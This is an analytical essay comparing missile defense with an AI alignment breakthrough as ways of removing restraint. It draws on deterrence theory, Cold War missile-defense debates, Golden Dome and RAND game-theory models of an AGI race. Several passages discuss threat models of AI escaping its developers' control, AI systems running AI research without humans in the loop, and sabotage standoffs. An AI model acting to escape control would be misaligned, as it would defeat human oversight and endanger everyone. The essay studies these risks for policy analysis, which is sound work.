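# What an Alignment Breakthrough Removes: Fear of One's Own AI Compared with Fear of Retaliation

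## Two kinds of restraint and the advances that weaken them

A state may hold back from using a powerful weapon because it fears retaliation from a rival, or because it fears the consequences of its own action regardless of how any rival responds. Deterrence theory, which developed around nuclear weapons, has mostly studied the fear of retaliation. The second kind of restraint, called self-deterrence, has received much less attention. New technology can weaken either kind, and a state that loses a reason for caution may do what it used to avoid.

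Suppose one state completes a shield that can stop nearly every missile fired at it, and another becomes convinced that it can control a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state had feared the missiles its rival would launch after an attack. The second had feared that its own AI might escape its makers' control and do enormous harm with no enemy involved. Both fears are now gone or nearly gone. But rivals can still sabotage or bomb the second state's data centers, and nothing it has learned about controlling AI changes that. The loss of one fear may therefore be more dangerous than the loss of the other, though it is unclear how much either fear was restraining anyone. Strategists have seldom compared the two cases, so much of the comparison has to be inferred from arguments they made for other purposes. In both cases, "the leader" is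 the state that gains the advance, and "the rival" is the state facing it.

### Punishment, denial and self-deterrence

In *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, the defense scholar Jeffrey Michaels (2024) starts from Alexander George and Richard Smoke's definition of deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. One way to do this is deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to inflict harm in reply, even if the attack succeeds. The other is deterrence by denial, which means showing the opponent that the action can be made to fail. Lebow and Stein (1995) include both in *Deterrence and the Cold War* when they describe a state that discourages challenges by being able to defend its commitments or to inflict unacceptable punishment. Nuclear retaliation is the standard case of punishment, while a well-defended border and the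 sabotage of a weapons project both work by denial.

Self-deterrence is restraint caused by fear of consequences that no adversary has threatened. The state still weighs costs against benefits, but it supplies the feared consequences itself, so in Michaels's shorthand B deters B.

A little arithmetic shows how the three fit together. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, an article of 1982–83, described deterrence as a comparison between the expected value of an action and the expected punishment, which depends on how much harm the other side can do and how likely it is to do it. Jervis stops at punishment. With terms added for the other restraints, a state acts when

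s × G > K + (p × C) + (q × L)

where G is what the state would gain, s is the chance that the action succeeds, K is the cost of the attempt, C is the harm that retaliation would do, p is the chance of retaliation, L is some harm that nobody has threatened, and q is the chance that the action brings it about. All of these are the state's own estimates, and they may be badly wrong. A missile shield lowers C. An advance that makes AI controllable lowers q. A rival who can sabotage the project lowers s.

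An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Leaving retaliation aside, suppose the gain from a superintelligence is 100, the cost of the attempt is 10 and the harm from losing control is 1,000. With a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of losing control, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss, including the cost of the attempt, is 210, so the state holds back. If an advance cuts the chance of losing control to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 20 and the state goes ahead. If a rival's saboteurs then reduce the chance of success to 5 percent, the expected gain falls to 5, less than the cost of the attempt alone. The real values of these quantities are disputed.

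### How self-deterrence came to have its present meaning

Michaels finds the word in use from the late 1970s, when it meant little more than self-restraint, usually the reluctance of the United States or NATO to use nuclear weapons. Some writers applied it to the fear that the Soviet Union would answer a nuclear strike in kind, which Michaels regards as a misuse because ordinary deterrence already covers it. Others applied it to NATO's reluctance to stop an invasion by exploding nuclear weapons on its own members' soil, especially in West Germany, and he thinks it fits this case better. A missile shield over the NATO countries would have eased the worry about Soviet retaliation, but it would not have protected the West Germans living where NATO planned to explode its own warheads.

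Jervis used the word for fears that have no basis in fact, where people are deterred by "figments of their own imagination." His example is the British belief, throughout the 1930s, that Germany would wipe out London at the start of a war. British analysts overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, mostly because they extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War. They also misread the German air force, which was meant mainly to support ground troops and had no plans or aircraft for strategic bombing. Germany encouraged the fear by exaggerating its strength, but Jervis attributes most of the error to the British, because several British groups found the fear useful. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the idea that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could point to the terrible destruction a war would bring, and their opponents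 could use the same estimates to argue for rearmament.

Jervis was writing about bombers, but his account of motivated error also applies to AI. A government might exaggerate the danger of its own systems, or officials eager to press ahead might accept weak evidence that the danger had passed.

In a 1984 article that Michaels quotes, Richard Ned Lebow moved the term "self-deterrence" away from misperception. He used it for the "domestic political, moral, and psychological costs" that leaders expect from a policy, which he thought might moderate states at least as much as the fear of external punishment. In 1995, Lebow and Stein used the term in another sense. They write that during the Middle East war of October 1973, Soviet leaders feared any war with the United States, and their fear "translated into self-deterrence". Leonid Brezhnev ruled out sending forces to help Egypt before the United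 States had practiced deterrence. The harm he feared would have come from an adversary, but in their account no American threat had produced his decision. This kind of self-deterrence is hard to separate from ordinary deterrence, because they also report that Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet ambassador on October 12 that American force would meet any Soviet intervention.

T. V. Paul, who studies why nuclear states have not used their weapons since 1945, tied self-deterrence to reputation. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, argues that because leaders understood how horrendous a nuclear attack would be, any state that launched one would damage its reputation, and that this prospect led nuclear states to deter themselves. In a 2016 definition quoted by Michaels, Paul refers only to "self-imposed reputational concerns" that arise from moral, legal and other norms.

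Michaels accepts that reputation matters, but he points out that leaders have also worried about third parties entering a war, allies, unrest at home and the burden of occupying what they conquer. He therefore defines successful self-deterrence as a potential attacker's restraint out of "fear of consequences other than those threatened by the adversary", whether those consequences are plausible or fanciful. His historical cases, which range from poison gas to Cuba, all concern war or covert action.

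Fear of one's own AI fits this definition well, because no adversary threatens the harm or would need to act for it to happen. It does not fit Paul's 2016 definition. A government that could run a superintelligence in perfect secrecy would no longer worry about its reputation, but it would be just as worried that the system might kill its citizens. Paul's earlier book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), comes somewhat closer because it also mentions the "unpredictability and enormity" of nuclear use, though as qualities that made the weapons less useful against non-nuclear states. Jervis's sense of the word would fit only if the fear turned out to be mistaken. Michaels's definition makes it possible to classify the fear without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

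It goes one step further than Michaels, who writes about decisions to use force. A state that builds a superintelligence has not attacked anyone, so building the system, or deciding to deploy it, has to count as the action the state refrains from.

### Superintelligence, loss of control and alignment

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Such a system would appeal to a defense ministry because it could invent weapons quickly. The paper mentions cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, and ways to find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear force depends on for its survival. These inventions could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist it. The paper also lists an anti-missile system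 that would take away an adversary's ability to strike back. The two advances may therefore not stay separate, because a state that trusted its superintelligence could ask it to design that system.

Loss of control, in the narrow sense, means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the phrase more broadly and describe three routes to it. Societies may hand over so many decisions to automated systems that people can no longer take them back. An individual may deliberately release a dangerous system. Or developers may let AI systems carry out AI research with no human in the loop, and lose control as each generation designs the next. To show how fast this last route could be, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development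 would fit into a year. They judge that with present safeguards a full-speed attempt would probably end in loss of control, but they acknowledge that nobody can safely run large-scale tests of the later stages.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to do what the people responsible for it intend. For the comparison with missile defense, an alignment breakthrough is an advance that convinces a state that its own very powerful AI will do what the state intends. Restraint depends on belief, so a state that trusts its method loses its fear even if that trust is mistaken. How low the perceived risk must fall before restraint ends is uncertain. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10 percent if the alternative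 were to fall behind a rival.

The same paper implies two limits on this idea. First, it expresses doubt that anyone will "solve" the control of self-improving AI once and for all, and compares the task to steering a large institution, which needs constant correction because it can drift from its mission. If this is right, confidence would probably build slowly and might fail again, and no single day would mark the breakthrough. Second, an AI that obeys its owner protects only against accidents. It does not stop a person with access from giving it a murderous order, and it offers other states no safety, since its owner may intend to dominate them.

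### The two advances side by side

In the table, "removed" assumes that the advance works as its owner hopes. In practice, a shield might let some missiles through, and an alignment method might leave some doubt.

| Advance | Fear removed | Fear left standing | Who would cause the feared harm | Before or after the leader acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working missile defense | Retaliation for an attack | Consequences that no adversary threatens, such as the loss of allies or a costly occupation | Removed: the rival. Left: allies, neutral states, the leader's own public, people under occupation | Removed: after the attack. Left: after the attack |
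| Alignment breakthrough | Loss of control of the leader's own AI | Sabotage of the AI project, or strikes on it | Removed: the leader's own AI. Left: the rival | Removed: after the leader builds the AI or sets it to work. Left: mostly before the AI is complete |

The shield removes the fear of retaliation but doesn't affect self-deterrence, while the alignment breakthrough removes the main source of self-deterrence and leaves the rival's threats in place. Retaliation comes too late to protect the rival from the attack, but a rival that sabotages an AI project in time may prevent the outcome it fears. Sabotage is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, although a threat to bomb other targets in response would be punishment.

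The United States and the Soviet Union considered the loss of retaliation dangerous enough to negotiate limits on missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The loss of self-deterrence through an alignment breakthrough has so far only been debated, and the disagreement is over how much the fear of losing control restrains states now. One position is that the fear restrains every state that shares it, so a breakthrough would free the leader from a real constraint. Another is that a catastrophe would strike everyone no matter who built the AI, so the risk weighs equally on racing and waiting and cancels out, leaving little restraint for a breakthrough to remove. A third, held by Hendrycks and his co-authors, is that rivals' threats of sabotage restrain states, in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Those threats would remain after a breakthrough.

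## What missile defense removes and what it leaves

Missile defense is the better understood of the two advances, because strategists argued about it for much of the Cold War. Their argument starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, gave the standard account in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967). He said the United States deterred attack by being able to do "unacceptable damage" to any aggressor even after a surprise first strike, an ability he called assured destruction. In his definition, a state has "first-strike capability" only if its attack would eliminate the other side's means of retaliation.

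An attacker cannot destroy every enemy weapon, because some are in submarines, in hardened silos or on aircraft ready to take off. If the attacker believes that the surviving weapons could ruin it and that the enemy would fire them, it has nothing to gain from attacking. According to McNamara, US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. To keep the damage below that level, a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy more than four-fifths of the alert weapons. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this protection from attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence would take constant effort.

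### Why a shield helps the side that strikes first

A shield weakens retaliation by stopping some of the weapons that a first strike missed. Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and the leader can destroy 900 of them in a surprise attack. The rival fires the other 100. Without a shield, all 100 reach the leader's cities, but a shield that stops 90 percent lets only 10 through. If the rival attacks first, the same shield faces all 1,000 warheads and lets 100 through, so it protects its owner best when its owner starts the war.

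Even without the shield, the leader did better by striking first, facing 100 warheads rather than 1,000. The shield lowers the damage in both cases and may make retaliation acceptable. Ten warheads on cities would still be a catastrophe, but a government that expected an attack within hours might prefer ten to a hundred. A real shield would probably favor the first striker even more, because a heavy attack can overwhelm a system that handles a light one well.

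This point confused people during the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defense program Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. In *"Star Wars": The Politics of Defense*, a published panel discussion, John Pike argued that if both sides had leaky defenses, whichever struck first could greatly limit the damage from retaliation. Lionel Abel could not see how equal defenses would produce an inequality. The inequality arises because the two shields would face attacks of very different sizes. Another panelist, George Chapline, said he knew of no rigorous argument about a leaky defense on only one side.

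Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at the research institute RAND, objects to the usual way of calculating deterrence in his memoir for RAND, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). That method compared the expected losses from striking first with those from peace. Kent argues that in a crisis, the calculation for waiting must also include the losses from going second, multiplied by the chance that the other side attacks. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that states may start a war from "the fear of being a poor second for not going first."

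Kent defined each side's cost of a nuclear war as

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(other))

where D is the share of a country's people, industry and other assets that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage a state fails to inflict on its enemy, at a lower weight than its own losses. For each side, Kent divided the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, and he multiplied the two ratios to get a stability index. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and 0 means that one side could escape all cost by doing so.

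To apply this formula to the warhead example, suppose that the leader and the rival each have 1,000 warheads for use against cities, and other weapons that can destroy 900 of the enemy's 1,000 in a first strike. Suppose also that 10 warheads destroy 10 percent of a country's assets, 100 destroy 50 percent and 1,000 destroy 80 percent. These figures are invented, but they follow Kent's assumption that each additional warhead hits a less valuable target.

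| Illustration | No shields | Only the leader has a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's cost of striking first | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Leader's cost of striking second | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Rival's cost of striking first | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Rival's cost of striking second | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Stability index | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the fall in the index comes from the leader's ratio, which drops from 0.59 to 0.25, while the rival's rises only from 0.59 to 0.61. But the rival can make the same calculation and now has more reason to expect an attack, which makes waiting more dangerous for it.

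Kent distinguished first-strike stability, which depends only on the two sides' forces, from crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misread intentions. His index covers only the forces, and he used it to compare different sets of forces rather than to measure how safe the world was.

### The case against defenses

McNamara had made a similar calculation with real forces. In late 1966, his *Draft Memorandum* to President Lyndon Johnson projected how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976. It compared a lighter missile defense system, with local defenses for 25 cities, to a heavier one covering 50.

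| US deaths, in millions | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 | 80 |
| Lighter shield, no Soviet reaction | 15 | 15 |
| Heavier shield, no Soviet reaction | 10 | 5 |
| Lighter shield, Soviet reaction | 90 | 75 |
| Heavier shield, Soviet reaction | 75 | 70 |

The right-hand column was what mattered to Soviet leaders because it showed how many Americans their retaliation could still kill. If a heavier shield cut that number from 80 million to 5 million, they could no longer count on deterring an American attack. McNamara therefore thought it "most unrealistic" to assume they would do nothing. They could bring the figure back up to 70 million by adding 650 mobile missiles. Both countries would then have spent heavily for little extra security.

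These figures only partly support the warhead example. Going first saves the United States 20 million lives without a shield, 5 million with the heavier shield, and none with the lighter one. In McNamara's projections, the danger came more from the collapse of retaliation after a first strike than from a growing advantage to striking first. He also noted that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack could shift the results considerably.

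McNamara had taken this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. According to *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967), Kosygin replied only that he saw nothing provocative in defending his country. That September, McNamara told an audience in San Francisco that an enemy could defeat any available system by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than there were interceptors. He called the problem the "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the speech, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech, he announced a limited missile defense against China.

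Critics have said that McNamara guessed at how Moscow would react. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, quotes the arms negotiator Kerry Kartchner, who found little evidence that McNamara had considered actual Soviet thinking. Kosygin's reply partly supports this criticism. But the memorandum contains good evidence of how a nuclear state reacts to missile defense, because the United States was already reacting to it. The Soviet Union was building a defense around Moscow and a second network, known as Tallinn, which some American analysts thought was meant only to stop bombers. Without waiting to find out whether they were right, Washington sped up a new submarine missile program and ordered land-based missiles with three separately aimed warheads each. It had also spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help missiles penetrate defenses.

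The two governments later accepted McNamara's reasoning in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972). Its preamble states that limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. The treaty banned nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

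In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that even if the technology worked, two countries with excellent shields could be less secure than two countries with none. No government could be sure that its shield would stay excellent, and small changes would matter far more than before. Another 50 warheads make little difference when 1,000 can already reach a country's cities, but when none can, a rival that finds a way to deliver 50 gains an enormous advantage. Both sides would therefore have strong reasons to look for such a method and to suspect that the other had found one. According to the essay *Variable MADness*, Glaser and Jervis both thought of mutual vulnerability as "a fact, not a policy," though they recognized that states had to invest in forces to create it.

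RAND's results only partly supported the case against defenses. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, found that the superpowers could move to nationwide defenses without passing through a period in which either had a great incentive to strike first, provided the defenses were highly survivable. A stable transition became less likely if an enemy could destroy the defenses, or if both sides kept adding silo-destroying weapons and left their own forces unprotected. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defenses built in competition with the other side's missiles generally erode stability. They allowed that a small enough system might stop accidental launches and third-country attacks without this effect, but the first phase of SDI appeared too large.

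### The reply in favor of defenses

Supporters of missile defense answer that a shield saves lives if deterrence fails and discourages small attacks, and that a major power has little to fear from a shield it can overcome cheaply. McNamara's own figures partly support them. Even after the Soviet reaction, the heavier shield would still have reduced American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 75 million. McNamara did not consider this reduction meaningful, but 25 million lives should count in the shield's favor.

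McNamara's estimates for small attacks are more striking: 25 Chinese missiles would kill 5 million Americans without a shield and none with a light one, while 75 would kill 10 million without it and 1 million with it. He thought such a shield would also stop missiles launched by accident and nearly end the threat of "nuclear blackmail" with one or two missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* reports that President George W. Bush made a related case in 2001, when he wanted security to rest on more than the "grim premise" that each side could destroy the other.

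But McNamara's memorandum does not mention that a shield that reduces the damage from 25 Chinese missiles to zero also removes whatever deterrent those missiles gave China. McNamara would not do this to the Soviet Union, because he expected it to respond. China was too weak to respond quickly, so a thin shield looked safe. A system that is only a modest precaution against a large nuclear power can therefore threaten a small one's second-strike capability.

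Whether a large power can cheaply offset a rival's missile defense depends on how much retaliation it thinks it needs. McNamara estimated that if Soviet leaders were content with being able to kill 22 million Americans, they could offset each dollar of American defense with 25 cents of missiles. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67. A defense that a rival can offset cheaply may be fairly harmless, but it is also fairly useless for saving lives in an attack by that rival.

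Some supporters go further and blame instability on the lack of defenses. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argues that governments with only offensive weapons could panic in an extreme crisis and launch first, because vulnerable nuclear forces invite attack. This is a good argument for defending missile silos, since interceptors there preserve their owner's ability to retaliate and so make a first strike against it less attractive. In McNamara's worst projection, 280 American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1974 if they were defended, compared with 90 if they were not. The argument does not extend to defending cities, because interceptors there weaken the other side's retaliation.

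### Golden Dome

The United States is now attempting a missile shield on the scale that the ABM Treaty prohibited. President Donald Trump ordered the system, since named Golden Dome, in January 2025. The plan covers missiles, aircraft and drones launched by any adversary, including Russia and China. Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch. To a Russian or Chinese planner, this could look much like the warhead example, in which one set of weapons destroys most of the missiles on the ground and the shield intercepts the rest. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the system in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, and the companion article in War on the Rocks, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, covers its strategic effects.

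Golden Dome is unlikely to work that well. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) examines its space-based interceptors, which would have to hit a missile during the few minutes when its engines are burning. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, *Эксперты США предупредили об уязвимости американской ПРО перед Россией и КНР*, the paper estimates that a defense against North Korea, China or Russia would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of satellites. Each would last about five years, so the United States would have to replace about a fifth of them every year. Russia and China could blind the satellites with lasers, shoot them down or build missiles that finish burning sooner. Vzglyad puts the expected cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion as of spring 2026. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) calls such a system close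 to unaffordable and warns that it could start an arms race without providing the promised protection.

The vulnerability of the satellites affects stability as well as cost. Kent and DeValk thought a stable transition depended on defenses that could survive an attack, and a shield in orbit may not survive one. In a crisis, an enemy would have a reason to attack the satellites before they could protect anything.

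A missile defense system that does not work can still be dangerous, because rivals plan for what it might become. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy. The War on the Rocks article says that Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles, and predicts more weapons designed to evade or attack defenses. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new delivery systems as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

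The public response to Golden Dome has so far been mostly protests. Russia and China issued a joint statement in May 2025 that called the project deeply destabilizing. They objected again in May 2026, saying that it contradicted the principle of balance between strategic offense and defense, as the Vietnamese news site Soha reported in *Vì sao Nga – Trung quyết phản đối Mỹ đưa vũ khí lên không gian?* That September, after the US Air Force secretary spoke of American weapons in orbit, Russia called for a binding treaty against weapons in space and China urged the United States to stop preparing for war there. China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal. Golden Dome may give it another reason to build, but cannot have started the expansion, because analysts spotted new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, well before Trump's order.

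### What remains after retaliation is gone

Even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would leave a rival able to retaliate with bombers, low-flying cruise missiles or a smuggled bomb. For this reason, McNamara wanted better air defenses alongside any shield. Kent and Thaler thought that the two sides could rely on defenses safely only if both had effective bombers.

Even if the leader could block every form of retaliation, the harms that nobody has threatened would remain. For example, breaking the nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that no state should use nuclear weapons, would damage the leader's reputation and alliances. But a leader who no longer feared foreign missiles might care less about foreign opinion, so missile defense could indirectly weaken this restraint.

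In a 2012 article, *Self-assured destruction*, the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon argued that a large nuclear attack could be suicidal for the attacker even if nobody fired back, because of its effect on the climate. Sunlight would heat the black smoke from burning cities and lift it into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years because no rain could wash it out. Robock and Toon considered a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs, which together have about 0.03 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. They predicted temperatures below those of the Little Ice Age, and cited studies in which harvests in parts of the United States and China fell by about 20 percent for four years and 10 percent for a decade.

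The dispute is mainly over how much smoke would rise too high for rain to remove. Earlier work by Robock, Toon and their colleagues assumed that about 5 million tons of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tons, but most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team started its climate model with 5 million tons at high altitude, its results were similar to the earlier ones, so the two groups disagree more about the fires than about the climate. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled an area with too little to burn. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led by Benjamin Wagman, found that the climate effects depend heavily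 on how much fuel a city contains.

A leader planning a disarming strike could try to exploit this uncertainty. The strike's main targets would be silos, airfields and submarine bases, and those away from cities would produce less smoke than the urban targets in Robock and Toon's scenario. The risk of climate damage from smoke would also deter only a government that believed in that risk. Still, interceptors cannot reduce the soot from a state's own attack, which might damage its harvests even if it had nothing to fear from enemy missiles.

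## The view that shared fear of losing control restrains the race

An AI that escaped its makers' control would harm other states as well as the one responsible for it, as would the smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war. On one view, this shared danger makes restraint possible, because no government wants to rush if the others don't.

Whether this view is right depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, each state does better by racing only if the other races, so two states that trust each other can both hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, uses a small model to show when the race is each kind of game. The report does not consider an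 alignment breakthrough, but its model can be used to work out how one would affect the race.

### The RAND model

Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to managing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Abraham and colleagues define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Neither country can stop the technology, so restraint in this model means building it carefully.

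The country that builds AGI first receives A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting what its rival developed. If only one country accelerates, the slower one finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. One country's expected payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

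| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an improvement of 0.5 − x. Finishing first rather than second is worth A − B, so the better odds are worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The price of these better odds is c. Staying at the baseline is the better choice when

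(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

and the countries are then in a coordination game. If the left side is larger than c, accelerating pays even against a cautious rival, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too. This raises its chance of finishing first from x to 0.5, a gain worth the same as before, and adds no further loss because both countries already bear c.

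### What a breakthrough does to the game

An example with invented figures shows how a breakthrough could change the game. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, and finishing first is worth an extra 80, so the threshold is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Let c be 30, with 20 from the risk of misaligned AI and 10 from misuse and war. In each cell, Country 1's payoff comes first.

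| Illustration before the breakthrough (c = 30) | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays at baseline | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

A country that accelerates alone gets 46 instead of 60, so neither country wants to move first. Now suppose a breakthrough removes the risk of misalignment and cuts c to 10.

| Illustration after the breakthrough (c = 10) | Country 2 stays at baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
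|---|---|---|
| Country 1 stays at baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

A country that accelerates alone now gets 66, so both accelerate and each gets 50, which is 10 points less than under mutual restraint, even though the technology has become safer. In this model, a breakthrough does harm only if the countries were already restraining themselves. If they had been racing, it would have raised each country's payoff from 30 to 50.

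Abraham and colleagues do not model this case or divide c into parts. Their c covers misuse, instability between great powers, and unaligned or uncontrolled AGI, though in one passage they describe it as the cost of unaligned or uncontrolled AGI alone. The division matters because if misalignment accounted for 12 of the 30 points, a breakthrough would leave c at 18, still above the threshold, and the game would still be a coordination game.

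The cost c is also the extra danger from haste. An alignment method that took years of testing to apply would hardly lower c, because a country in a hurry could not use it. A breakthrough would end restraint in this model only if it made fast development safe.

The model also gives both countries the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the risks, an acknowledged limitation. A real breakthrough would probably reach one state first. Suppose that acceleration by the leader alone now lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 10, while any acceleration by the rival still lowers them by 30. The leader accelerates whatever the rival does. The rival gets 34 if it stays at the baseline and 30 if it accelerates too, so it holds back. Its expected payoff has fallen from 60 to 34, while the leader's has risen from 60 to 66. Fear of its own AI still restrains the rival but no longer restrains the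 leader. This result depends on the RAND assumption that finishing second is worth something. If the rival expected to lose from finishing second, as a state facing domination might, it would race as well.

### If countries can change their minds

Governments do not set the pace of AI development once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also analyze a game with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect some interim return from ordinary progress in AI and play again. In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it. Mutual restraint is stable if

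((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the interim return to each country when both hold back, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Let p be 0.5 in the illustration. Before the breakthrough, restraint survives even if accelerating alone brings up to 14 points more per round. After the breakthrough, restraint survives only if it brings over 6 points more than accelerating alone.

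Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Under a rule known as grim trigger, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose that interim returns are the same at either pace. After the breakthrough, a country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, the rival starts racing too and the country can expect only 50. With p at 0.5 the average is 58, slightly less than the 60 it would get from continued restraint. More generally, restraint holds when

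c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

so if AGI had only a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, any c above 1.6 would be enough. A breakthrough that ends restraint in the one-round game might therefore fail to end it here, unless it removed nearly all of the shared danger.

But this restraint is only partly self-deterrence. The country holds back because its rival would respond by racing, although the danger left in c makes that response painful. The restraint also depends on each side noticing quickly when the other accelerates. If AI systems doing AI research could take a country to AGI before its rival noticed, there would in effect be only one round.

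Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, is less hopeful about repeated play. In Root's model, the United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as does the prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes. When Root adds cumulative dangers, including misuse, misalignment and proliferation, conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation could appear. This supports the earlier RAND model's finding that shared danger can make cooperation possible, but it also suggests that an alignment breakthrough would remove only one of several reasons to cooperate.

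### How much trust restraint needs

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Its argument starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A system able to defeat every other army could also destroy the state that lost control of it. An advantage that large would probably also require extremely fast progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and argues only that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also believe in the danger of losing control of it.

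Katzke and Futerman take restraint to mean not building superintelligence at all, which is stricter than keeping to the baseline pace in the RAND model. In their illustrative payoffs, as the text describes them, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman expect this threshold to fall as the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and a mutual race grows. Inspections could therefore support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

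The same reasoning works in reverse, though they do not apply it to a breakthrough. In the one-round RAND model, a country should stay at the baseline if its confidence that the rival will do so is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

which in the illustration is 16 divided by c. The required confidence is 53 percent when c is 30, 80 percent when c is 20 and 94 percent when c is 17. Once c falls to 16, even certainty gives a country no reason to prefer restraint. An inspection system that made each side 70 percent confident in the other would be good enough at the start, but would fail by the time c reached 20. If confidence in alignment grows gradually, restraint could collapse well before anyone announced a breakthrough.

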